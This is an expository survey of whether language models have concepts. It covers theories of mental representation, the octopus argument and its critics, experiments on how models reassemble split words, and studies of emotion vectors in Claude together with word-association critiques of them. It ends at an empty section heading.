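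Informational theories hold that a state represents something by carrying information about it, while causal theories require the right causal relation between the two. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes a model's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this chain may be enough for the model to represent cats. They add that any causal theory has to allow indirect links, since a barometer reading represents a coming storm even though the two are linked only by a common cause, a drop in air pressure. On these theories, a model trained on text could also represent surprise. But its activations carry information about every link in the chain, including the surprised people, the writers who described them and the words those writers chose. Correlation alone doesn't determine which of these the activations represent.

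Simple causal theories also have trouble explaining how a representation can be wrong. Millière and Buckner give the standard example of a frog with a neural state that is usually caused by flies but occasionally by bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong.

Inferential-role theories, also called conceptual-role theories, say that a state's content consists in its connections to other states. On these theories, a state is about surprise if it becomes active when the model reads that something happened that a character didn't expect, and if it leads to conclusions such as that she hadn't prepared for it. Text provides plenty of evidence about these connections, so these theories are the most favourable to the claim that language models have concepts. Their defenders disagree about whether the connections must also include perception and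 action.

Structural theories require the relations among internal states to mirror the relations among the things represented, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. According to Yetman, Patel and Pavlick tested this by giving a GPT model sixty examples that paired colour names with numerical colour codes from one part of the spectrum, then asking it to name codes from another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when the pairings were random. They then rotated the whole colour space, which gave each name a different code but kept the relations between the colours, and the model scored 36 percent. It is unlikely to have memorised the rotated pairings, so Yetman concludes that it had learned how colours relate to one another.

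The rotated condition also exposes a weakness of structural theories. The structure fitted the altered codes as well as the real ones, so the examples, not the structure, determined which code each name applied to. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that several sets of things can share a structure, and that structural theories may therefore need another condition to determine what a state refers to.

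Teleosemantic theories supply such a condition by appealing to function. A state represents what it was selected to track. If natural selection favoured a frog's state because it tracked flies, the state is mistaken when a bee triggers it. Training also selects, in a sense, because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. Goldstein and Levinstein think this is close enough to evolution, although mutations are random and adjustments to the weights are not. They also argue that representing the world can be a means of predicting text, because understanding physics helps predict a physics textbook.

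Millière and Buckner are more doubtful about pretraining. They accept that next-token prediction selects for states that track grammar. But tracking grammar is a function within language, and they don't think next-token prediction obviously selects for states that track the world.

It can be difficult to determine what an internal state represents. Toads, for example, have a perceptual state that helped their ancestors catch flies, but the philosopher Karen Neander holds that it represents small, dark, moving objects, because those are what it responds to. Similarly, training may have favoured a model's "surprise" state because it tracks surprised characters or because it tracks passages of a certain kind, and the two nearly always occur together in the training data.

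### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no amount of text could teach a model meaning. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Form alone doesn't provide enough information to learn that relation.
4. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

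Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to convey. They define understanding as working out i from e. A person who says "Open the window!" intends something about an actual window. Words also have a conventional meaning that stays the same across contexts. Bender and Koller hold that this meaning must also connect to the world, for instance through a way of testing whether a sentence is true.

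Premise 3 is based on what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn the language from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition consists of more Chinese words, which are themselves defined in Chinese. Bender and Koller think that a model trained on text is in the same position.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus has never encountered a coconut or a rope and can't build the device, so it replies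 "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages. A may accept this reply, but only because A reads meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, and the octopus can't give a useful answer.

Bender and Koller put a similar question about a bear to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models did better. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a blog post about the debate, describes how the blogger Gwern Branwen got reasonable-sounding advice about bears from GPT-3 after some work on the prompts. The post argues that this misses the point, because the bear example is about the ability to deal with new situations, and GPT-3 may have been recalling published safety advice. That is a fair reply to one example, but Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test,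 so each harder test that such a system passes makes their prediction less plausible. No single success can refute it, since they claim only that the system would fail some test.

Premise 2 limits the argument's scope. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, whether of characters, words or sentences. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this definition excludes models that also learn from images. It arguably also excludes models that developers have trained further on ratings or on whether their code runs.

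Goldstein and Levinstein also question premise 3. Scientists form hypotheses about microscopic processes from the patterns those processes produce, and a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what sort of world produces such messages. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments in which transformers learned to track the hidden states of a process from its output alone. These experiments show that premise 3 is not true of every hidden process, but the processes tested were much simpler than human life, so the results don't show how much a model can recover about coconuts or surprise.

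### Replies to the octopus argument

Piantadosi and Hill reject premise 1 because they think Bender and Koller assume without argument that reference is the key to meaning. "Justice" has no object that anyone could point to. "Postage stamp" does, but its referents don't seem to determine its meaning either. A country could make its stamps from glass, or too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. People know what the term means without having considered every possible stamp, because they know that a stamp is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that meaning comes mainly from a concept's role among other concepts, and that reference is one optional part of that role.

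On this view, the octopus has part of the concept of a coconut but lacks other parts, such as what one looks like. Similarly, people who didn't yet know that water is H₂O lacked part of the concept of water, but their word "water" still had meaning.

Piantadosi and Hill also answer premise 3. They argue that human concepts produced the text, so the text is evidence about those concepts, just as the moon's movements are evidence about gravity. They cite a result on dynamical systems in which researchers reconstructed the geometry of a multidimensional system from a one-dimensional record. This shows that a poor record can hold more information than one would guess, but not that text holds enough for any particular concept. To find out whether it does, Piantadosi and Hill say, researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another, because its architecture and training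 data don't settle the question.

The view also has difficulties. Millière and Buckner point out that the philosopher Ned Block's original version of conceptual role included connections to sensory inputs and behaviour. In people, the concept of surprise connects to the sight of raised eyebrows and to hiding behind a sofa before a party. A model trained only on text has neither connection. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise argues that inferential accounts need some contact with the world, as when a person points and says "this is a cat". A defender can reply that if every missing connection changed the concept, a blind person and a sighted person could not share the concept of surprise. That reply is fair, but the defender must still explain which connections matter.

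Mandelkern and Linzen keep reference as a requirement but deny that each speaker needs direct contact with the thing referred to. Millière and Buckner explain that this view builds on Saul Kripke's theory that a name refers through a chain of uses going back to when someone introduced it. A person who knows almost nothing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, or has false beliefs about him, can still refer to him by using his name. If language models count as members of the linguistic community, the words they write could refer in the same way.

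Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Koch replies that a model's design can take the place of this intention, because developers build the model to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can pass on reference. Koch's argument covers proper names and terms for natural kinds, so it applies to "surprise" only if emotions are natural kinds.

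Mandelkern and Linzen's argument, even if correct, concerns the words a model writes. Goldstein and Levinstein separate this from the question of whether the model has a mind, using the example of a person who pronounces French sentences without knowing any French. The sentences may well mean something, but the speaker could say the French word for "surprise" without connecting it to any concept. Similarly, a model's word "surprise" could refer to surprise even if nothing inside the model represented it. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument therefore counts against Bender and Koller's conclusion about meaning but gives little support to the claim that models have concepts.

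Mollo and Millière ask instead how the vectors inside a model could be about the world. According to Harding, they think that conceptual role alone can't explain reference, and that the task a model performs must involve the world. Pretraining doesn't seem to meet this second condition. But training a model on human preferences favours internal states that contribute to factually accurate answers, and Mollo and Millière argue that this can give those states the function of tracking facts. Millière and Buckner conclude that a model needs neither a camera nor a body to represent the world, and that having them wouldn't be enough.

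A sceptic could object that raters reward answers they believe to be accurate, so training selects for answers that match the raters' opinions. The objection is serious where raters are often wrong. It is weaker for a question such as whether Mara was surprised, because she exists only in the story and the judgment of careful readers is about the best standard available.

### What experiments on activations could settle

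In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, roughly half thought that a model could learn to understand language in a non-trivial way from text alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports this figure and Ellie Pavlick's argument that the question is ultimately empirical and that researchers should answer it by studying the models' representations.

Much of the dispute about "surprise" is empirical. Experiments can show whether one internal state responds to many descriptions of surprise, whether it distinguishes a Mara who knew about the party from one who didn't, and whether later layers use it. Comparing a model before and after post-training could also show when the state acquired its effects, which bears on Mollo and Millière's argument. Goldstein and Levinstein mention later work suggesting that Othello-GPT relies on thousands of narrow rules alongside its model of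 the board. A "surprise" state could similarly turn out to be a collection of separate rules for parties, lottery wins and burglaries.

Such experiments could refute a sceptic who means that models track only wording, but not one who means that whatever a model tracks isn't really about surprise. Two researchers could agree about every activation in a model and still disagree about whether meaning requires reference, whether other people's writing counts as contact with the world, and whether training can give a state a function. Harding points out that the grounding problem is largely independent of the problem of finding out which features a particular model represents. Solving the first wouldn't solve the second, and researchers would need to identify a model's internal states to explain what it does even if the grounding problem remained unsolved.

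## How pieces of a word become a word inside the model

Experiments show that language models combine pieces like "un", "h" and "appiness" into words, mostly in their early layers. Researchers call this process detokenization. Without it, premise 3 of the sceptical argument, that tokens are often meaningless pieces of words, would be a serious obstacle to models having concepts.

The pieces of a word often give little indication of its meaning. For example, Meta's Llama 2 receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means "north" or "east" (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*).

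Detokenization has two steps. First, attention carries information from the earlier pieces to the last one. The model can assemble the whole word only at the last piece, because no position receives information from later ones, and at "un" the word could still be "unfair" or "unless". Second, the feed-forward part of a layer combines the information from the earlier pieces with the vector for the last piece and adds the result to the residual stream. Later layers can then use the state at "appiness" as a state for "unhappiness".

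The first step is visible in the weights of OpenAI's GPT-2. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) calculated which earlier tokens the model's first attention layer favours, without running the model on any text. The layer favours nearby tokens, and some of its heads also favour tokens that would form a word with the current one. For "iens", the top-ranked earlier token in two heads was "sap", as in "sapiens", and for "tarian" it was "Liber" in one of them. The weights show which pieces the model tends to bring together, but checking whether the result is a word requires examining the model's activations.

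### Reading the word off the last piece

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether Llama 2's activations distinguish real words from invented ones. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by swapping tokens between words, keeping each token in its usual position so that "ing" stayed at the end. A simple classifier then labeled the activations at each last token according to the most similar labeled examples. Its accuracy was little better than chance in the first layers but reached 89 percent at layer 13.

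Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last piece of longer words to check whether the model was only recognising pieces that often occur together. The pieces up to that point also belong together, but accuracy reached only 61 percent. This makes familiarity a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a complete word is also a longer familiar sequence.

In a second experiment, Kaplan and colleagues tested which word the state represents. They split words that are single tokens, such as "cats", into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts", and compared the state at the last piece with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. In layer 15 of Llama 2, the closest embedding was that of the original word more than 80 percent of the time, and 93.2 percent of the words were matched correctly in at least one layer. When they used typing errors instead of clean splits,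 the figure was about 40 percent.

Words without their own token need a different test because there is no embedding to compare them with. Kaplan and colleagues wrote a prompt asking the model to repeat a word twice, and put the state from the word's last piece where the word should be. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the correct word, piece by piece, in up to 64 percent of cases, though it had never received such a state as input in training. The researchers conclude that the model has an inner lexicon, a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary.

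They could not recover 22.6 percent of these words from any layer. Some may be missing from the lexicon, but the test also requires the model to follow an instruction about an unfamiliar kind of input, so a failure doesn't prove that the word is absent.

### What happens to the pieces

If the last position represents the whole word, the model may no longer need information there about which pieces the word came from. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from a single state in Llama 2 and Llama 3. At most positions, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens several layers up. At the last piece of a word or name, their accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, an effect the researchers call erasure. For example, the probes could no longer identify either "Star" or "Wars" from the state at "Wars" in "Star Wars".

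The researchers used the probes to search for the units a model works with. They gave a sequence of tokens a higher score when the probes showed more loss of information about tokens inside it and less about tokens outside it. In 500 Wikipedia articles, this method recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2, of which 44.9 percent were words or names of several tokens, but it missed most of the words and names in the articles. For Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times larger, only 5 percent of the recovered sequences were such words or names, and others were longer expressions like "gold medalists". The method is therefore a poor way to list a model's words, but the results suggest that the units can be larger than words.

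"Erasure" is also too strong if it means that the information is gone. In Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test, the same model wrote out all the pieces of a word from one vector, so it could still recover the spelling. More likely, the early layers replace a record of the separate tokens, which a linear probe can read, with a representation of the word from which later layers can recover the tokens.

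### Measuring a successful reconstruction

Kaplan and colleagues showed that the word appears, and roughly where. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, set out to find which components produce it. They used 8,933 English words that Llama 2-7B's tokenizer encodes as one token and that they could also split into pieces. The unsplit word provides a standard of comparison. They call their measure canonicity:

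canonicity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a is the state at the last piece of the split word, and b is the state when the same word is a single token. Both come from layer 30 of 32, counting from zero, just before the final layer prepares the next-token prediction. A value of 1 means the two states point in the same direction.

Canonicity predicts whether the model will continue from a split word as it would from the unsplit word. The most probable next token was the same for both in 78 percent of cases among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and in 24 percent among the lowest fifth.

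When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model's predictions for what comes next are close to those for the unsplit word and include "technology" and "manufact", the beginning of "manufacturing". When it is split into "advance" and "d", the predictions include "raft" and "iet". The model seems to have treated the "d" as the start of a new word, such as "draft" or "diet".

### Tracing the two steps

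To separate the effects of attention and the feed-forward part, Busigin and Pinter compared pairs of splits that share one piece. "Po|or" has a canonicity of 0.91 and "err|or" only 0.48, although both end in "or". Both runs start with the same embedding at that last piece, so the difference must come through attention. "Fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51) share their first piece instead, so attention brings in nearly the same information, and the difference must come from how the model processes the last piece.

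Busigin and Pinter then patched activations from the successful run into the failed one. In the first kind of pair, they copied an attention output from "po|or" into "err|or" and measured how similar the final state became to that of "poor". They report the share of the gap that the patch closed:

share closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

The similarity averaged 0.44 without a patch and 0.91 in the successful run. Copying the attention output at Layer 1 (the second layer, since the count starts from zero) raised it to 0.69, which closed 53 percent of the gap. Copying any other single component closed less.

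When the two words shared their first piece, the same patch closed only 1 percent of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output at Layer 1 closed 53 percent. The two results fit the two steps, in which attention delivers information about the earlier piece and the feed-forward part combines it with the last piece.

Attention also carries information between whole words, so Busigin and Pinter tried the patch on pairs like "the cat" and "a cat". It closed 6.2 percent of the gap for these pairs, compared with 50.8 percent for split words on a comparable measure. The attention patch also raised how often the failed split's most probable next token matched that of the other word, from 3.5 percent of cases to 27.6 percent. A patch from an unrelated word raised it only to 3.9 percent.

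Three attention heads at Layer 1 account for most of the effect, but the vectors they output have an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word. Most of the word's representation therefore has to come from the feed-forward part.

Longer words take more layers, though not in proportion to their length. For two-piece words, the state at the last piece contained enough information by Layer 2 to close 80 percent of the gap. For six-piece words, this took until Layer 6. The middle pieces help pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the states at all the middle pieces of a successful five-piece word with those from its failed partner, canonicity fell by up to 21 percent.

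Busigin and Pinter found both steps in all twelve models they tested. The depth at which they happened depended on how a model encodes each token's position. Models that encode the distance between tokens by rotating their query and key vectors closed 80 percent of the gap by layers 1 to 5, while models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position did so by layers 5 to 10. The largest of the twelve has 7.1 billion weights, so the details may differ in the much larger models people use today.

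The study covers only words that also exist as single tokens, because canonicity needs an unsplit version for comparison. A model that always splits "unhappiness" has no such version. Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test shows that models can form a single state for many such words, but not that they use the same mechanism to do so. Because canonicity measures agreement with the model's usual state, a split could score low and still lead to a usable representation in some other form.

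### Stored or composed

The two groups disagree about what the feed-forward part does. Kaplan and colleagues think it retrieves words from memory. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the feed-forward outputs that resembled the whole word, which came from about 5 percent of the layers. The share of words they could read off fell from 85 to 18 percent, while removing the same number of outputs at random had little effect. Busigin and Pinter think the feed-forward part composes the word from the last piece and the information that attention brings.

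Their evidence comes from multiplying the feed-forward output at Layer 1 by a factor α. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1, the normal value, and fell when they increased α further. They argue that if the model looked the word up in a table, the word should appear suddenly at some threshold.

This argument is weaker than it looks because Busigin and Pinter changed the strength of the feed-forward output after the model had computed it. A vector fetched whole from a table could also have a gradually growing effect if they increased its strength gradually. The experiment shows that later layers respond smoothly to the output, but not how the model produced it.

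The weights must store some information about specific combinations of pieces. Feucht and colleagues give the example of "patrolling", which is split into "pat" and "rolling" and whose meaning nobody could work out from patting and rolling. Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon rather than a strict table. It combines several vectors to form a word and may store the same word in more than one layer. On that description the two accounts are close, and the remaining dispute is over how much of each word is specific to it and how much comes from general rules for combining pieces.

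How models combine the pieces of a word may vary between models. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) studied 3,432 words that can each be split into one token or two, such as "limit", which can also be "li" plus "mit". They gave each piece to a model separately, added the two resulting vectors, and checked whether the sum matched the vector for the whole word, after a rotation fitted on other words. In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, it often did throughout the network. In two Llama 3 models, it matched only moderately at the embedding layer and hardly at all afterwards, unless the model had received both pieces together. Peng and colleagues suggest that the Llama models may rely more on memorised combinations. Adding the vectors worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared", than for words without them, as one would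 expect if the models partly build words from their parts.

### Pieces between the token and the word

If models build words in stages, some intermediate pieces should have representations too. Evidence for this comes from work on expanding models' vocabularies. Qwen3's tokenizer produces about ten times as many tokens for text in Odia, a language of eastern India, as for the same content in English, which makes the model slower and more expensive to use in Odia. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) looked for new tokens to add by finding token sequences that the model already combines. They applied Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test to parts of words as well as whole words.

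In one example, the tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The model could repeat "Lay" from the state at "ay" after the first layer, but it could repeat "Layla" from the state at "la" only at the fifth. Mehta and colleagues found the same gradual merging in several languages, including Gujarati. They infer that parts of words serve as steps toward the whole word, so the model's lexicon isn't a plain list that a string is either on or off.

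Including these parts gave them two to three times as many new tokens as whole words alone. After further training of the embeddings, the model performed only slightly worse in many languages with non-Latin scripts than it did with whole words alone. The intermediate states are therefore usable as well as readable. But a model can also represent a unit that is larger than a token and still only a piece of spelling, such as the "Lay" in "Layla", which is unrelated to the verb "lay".

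### When the split goes wrong

A model doesn't need a word to be split into meaningful pieces to recover it, and such a split doesn't guarantee that it will, as Busigin and Pinter's examples show. "Show|n" separates a verb from its ending, yet after it the model predicts "ights", as if the "n" began "nights". "Sh|own" follows no rule of English, but the model continues it almost exactly as it continues "shown". "Advance|d" and "ad|vanced" show the same pattern. Busigin and Pinter chose the words in their list from those with the largest differences between splits, so these cases don't show how often sensible splits fail.

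Models handle whole texts with unusual splits better than these examples suggest. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly split all the words in their prompts and tested three models on 20 English-language benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4 percent of its normal performance with random splits, and 90.8 percent when every character was a separate token. OLMo 2, a weaker model, kept 73.1 and 62.0 percent. A longer text probably helps because the surrounding words narrow down what each word could be.

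Models normally needed post-training to answer such prompts. Models with only pretraining produced text like "I aam glade tio hear", even when they seemed to understand the question. Zheng and colleagues explain that both kinds of model treat odd splits as misspellings. A model trained only to continue text also continues the misspelling, whereas one trained to answer questions doesn't have to copy the question's style.

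Random splits hurt performance more in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, repeated the splits in 27 languages. Performance fell by an average of 24 percent in Llama 3.1, 11 percent in Qwen3 and 10 percent in Gemma 3, with larger drops in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into more pieces. Models learn detokenization less reliably for some languages than for others.

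### Tokens without a word behind them

The opposite failure occurs when a string has its own token but the model has learned almost nothing about it. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, often from different text than they use to train the model. A username that is frequent in the tokenizer's text can get its own token but hardly appear in the model's training text. The best-known case is "SolidGoldMagikarp". According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), Rumbelow and Watkins first documented such tokens systematically in 2023, when they found some that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not repeat correctly.

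Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, searched for these under-trained tokens in many models. They picked out tokens with suspicious embeddings and gave the model repetitive prompts that would make it repeat any normal token. If the model gave the token a probability below 1 percent, they counted it as under-trained. The confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary. Some, such as "TheNitrome", are left over from the tokenizer's merges, in this case as a step towards "TheNitromeFan".

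The mismatch between the two collections seems to matter a great deal. Land and Bartolo confirmed 200 under-trained tokens in GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer but learned from different text, and 10 in GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same collection. Later models have also had the problem. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) classes 46.6 percent of the longer Chinese tokens in the vocabulary of GPT-4o and several other OpenAI models as polluted, mostly by phrases from online gambling and adult content, and reports that the models cannot understand them.

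How well a model represents a word depends on training, not on the size of the tokens. A model can have a good representation of "poor" even when the word is split into "po" and "or", and almost no representation of "SolidGoldMagikarp" even when it is a single token.

### A word is not yet a concept

Premise 3 therefore does not support the sceptic's conclusion, even for tokens that mean nothing by themselves, because the model can still form a single state for the word, which later layers use.

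The model can also use that state to retrieve some of what it has learned about the thing the word names. Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries in two and asked Llama 2 for their capitals. It answered correctly 88 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 41 percent when they removed the feed-forward outputs that resembled the country's name, but only to 74 percent when they removed random outputs. However, the names of countries and capitals often occur together in text, so an association between two words could explain the correct answers.

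Canonicity leaves the same question open because it compares a split word with the same word unsplit. If the model's state for "surprise" contained only the word's usual neighbours, a perfect reconstruction from pieces would contain only those neighbours too. An inner lexicon could also have separate entries for "surprise" and "astonished" without representing anything they have in common.

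## Surprise as a word, a concept and a state

In an unusually large study published in 2026, researchers at Anthropic examined how a model represents surprise and 170 other emotions, and looked for evidence of something more than words. Critics soon showed that simple word associations could produce much of the same evidence. People call several different things surprise, and it helps to separate them before weighing the two sides.

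### Four things called surprise

Besides the word and the concept, "surprise" can mean a model's surprisal at a token, or the condition of being surprised.

Surprisal measures prediction error and has no fixed connection with surprise. Suppose a model reads "Much to my" and gives "surprise" a probability of 0.8. If that word comes next, its surprisal is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, which is low even though the text is about surprise. If the model reads a stranger's phone number and gives each possible next digit a probability of 0.1, the surprisal is about 2.30 whichever digit comes next, although nobody in the text is surprised.

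A language model does not receive its own surprisal as an input. Once a token is in the input, later layers could estimate how unexpected it was, but a model could do this without being able to infer whether Mara expected her party.

A person is surprised when something she expected turns out to be wrong. She usually stops what she is doing, turns her attention to the unexpected thing and feels something. A model could identify every surprised character in a novel without being surprised itself.

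The evidence below is about the concept, and the rival explanation is again that the model has only word associations.

### A vector for each emotion

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They listed 171 emotion words, including "surprised", "astonished" and "shocked", and 100 story topics, such as a tree falling on a neighbour's property. The model wrote twelve stories of about a paragraph each for every combination of topic and emotion, 205,200 in total. The researchers told the model not to use the emotion word or any direct synonym, so a story about surprise had to convey it through what the character did, said, thought or physically felt.

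The researchers ran the stories through the model and recorded its residual stream, averaging over the tokens from the 50th onward, where the emotion should be apparent. If mₑ is the average for all stories about emotion e, the emotion vector is

vₑ = mₑ − (1/171) Σ_f m_f, with f running over all 171 emotions

Subtracting the overall average removes what the stories have in common. The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so most of the topics' effect cancels too. As a precaution, the researchers also ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and found the directions along which its activations varied most. They took enough of these directions to account for half the variation and removed them from every emotion vector. Most of their results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

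### Stories that never name the emotion

Sofroniew and colleagues tested the vectors on twelve messages that each suggest an emotion without naming it. In the message for surprise, a user's best friend of twenty years has just confessed to inventing an entire life story, and the user asks how to process this. They measured the model's state at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. The vector for the intended emotion generally stood out. The "loving" vector was also active for all twelve messages, which suggests the state at the colon partly reflects the sympathetic reply the model is about to write.

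Something in the model therefore connects the friend's confession with stories about other surprised people, although neither contains the word. Making such a connection is the most obvious test for a concept, but *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) showed that a much simpler system can pass a version of it.

Barenholtz used three sets of static word embeddings (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText). He represented each story by the average of its words' vectors, so word order had no effect and no network processed the text. Anthropic had not released its stories, so he took 709 from an independent replication, in which a small Qwen model had followed the same prompt for twelve emotions. The replication had already discarded 493 texts, nearly all because they named an emotion. Barenholtz built a direction for each emotion by the same method as Sofroniew and colleagues, and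 tested the directions on 188 stories on topics he had held back.

Barenholtz reports the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen story about an emotion scores higher than a randomly chosen story about another one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the averaged word vectors reached 0.84 to 0.88. When the vectors were used to pick one of the twelve emotions for each story, the pick was correct for 41 to 51 percent of the stories, compared with 8.3 percent by chance. He then tried directions made without stories, using only the static vector of each emotion's name. These still reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80, and their picks were correct 28 to 33 percent of the time.

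The ban on naming the emotion doesn't prevent this, because the vocabulary that goes with the word remains. Barenholtz points to the example story that Sofroniew and colleagues give for "desperate", in which a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he faces arrest. The story never uses "desperate", but it is full of words that often occur near that word. The same would be true of a story about surprise with gasps, wide eyes and a dropped glass.

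A model that wrote stories under such a ban might rely on stock phrases more than people do, so Barenholtz also tested Reddit comments that people had labelled with 27 emotions. About a quarter of the comments contained an emotion word or a synonym, and removing them lowered the AUC only from 0.79–0.82 to 0.78–0.81.

If a concept consists in its connections to other concepts, knowing which situations go with desperation is part of having the concept. But averaged word vectors also capture which situations go with desperation, and nobody supposes that they have the concept. Barenholtz's results show that classifying stories that omit the word is too easy a test. They don't show how much better Claude would do, because he didn't run it on his stories.

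### Places, dates and pain

Barenholtz's objection applies to more than emotions. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that they could use linear probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of historical figures from the activations of Llama 2. They called such representations "the basic ingredients of a world model". Barenholtz repeated the analysis on two of their datasets, which cover 39,585 places and 37,539 people. He tried averaged word vectors and also static vectors computed for individual Wikipedia articles, which differ even for towns that share a name.

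The table compares the representations on the items that have such an article vector. R² is the share of variation a probe accounts for, and the errors are medians.

| Representation | Places, R² (latitude / longitude) | Error | Year of death, R² | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Static article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
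| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The transformers clearly do better than averaged word vectors, and Llama 2 places towns much more precisely than the article vectors do. But much of the advantage comes from getting the right country or century. Predicting latitude from a place's country alone gives an R² of 0.96. Within a country, Llama 2's predicted latitudes correlate with the true ones at only 0.35, compared with 0.06 for GloVe's. When Barenholtz held back a whole continent during training, predictions from every representation were worse than guessing the average location.

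Word associations can provide a lot of coarse geographic information, even when the words don't specify locations. Names of eastern places tend to have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places to "ucla" and "purdue". The comparison somewhat favors the article vectors, because a transformer has to identify each place from its name, and the article vectors come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the test items.

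Barenholtz also tested pain, which is closer to emotion, by rerunning a study in which Valen Tagliabue and colleagues had found a "pain" direction in 25 language models. Averaged word vectors distinguished sentences about pain from matched controls with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the models. The word vectors largely failed to distinguish pain from intense positive experiences, with an AUC of 0.66 to 0.71, whereas Tagliabue and colleagues report that all 25 models could do this. Barenholtz notes that richer word associations might explain the models' success here too.

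### How the vectors are arranged

Sofroniew and colleagues found that similar emotions have similar vectors, as they should if the vectors represent emotion concepts. Two properties account for much of the variation among the vectors. The most important direction runs from unpleasant to pleasant, which psychologists call valence, and another roughly follows arousal, which is higher in outrage than in nostalgia. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, these directions correlated with the human ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. The researchers don't find this surprising and think a simple embedding model might show a similar structure.

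In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) tested whether the arrangement appears in another model and how much of it exists before any layer runs. He used the pretrained-only version of Google's Gemma 2 27B and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories following the original design. At layer 31 of 46, valence correlated with the human ratings at 0.72 and arousal at 0.67.

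Hollowell counts valence as replicated but not arousal, although the correlation for arousal is almost the same as in Claude. He required each property to remain stable across layers and across smaller sets of emotions. Arousal appeared as a distinct second direction only in the later layers and with all 171 emotions. When he drew random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation for arousal fell to 0.43. He also cites work by van der Ben and colleagues in which arousal correlations peaked at 0.17 to 0.21 with one collection of stories and at 0.41 to 0.45 with another.

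To find out what the layers add, Hollowell averaged Gemma's fixed token embeddings over the same stories. Without any processing by the network, valence correlated with human ratings at 0.48, and "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.960, compared with 0.987 at layer 31. The closeness of such vectors is therefore little evidence that the model has gone beyond word associations. The correlation for arousal was only 0.18 in the embeddings but 0.67 at layer 31, so the network must have computed most of that from the words in context.

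This is only weak evidence against a sceptic's view, because intensity is a broad property of emotions that a context-sensitive system of word associations could plausibly track. Hollowell's results show that Claude's emotion structure isn't unique to Claude and doesn't require training as an assistant. However, they concern emotion as Claude writes it, because Claude wrote the stories for both studies.

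### Where the vectors respond in ordinary text

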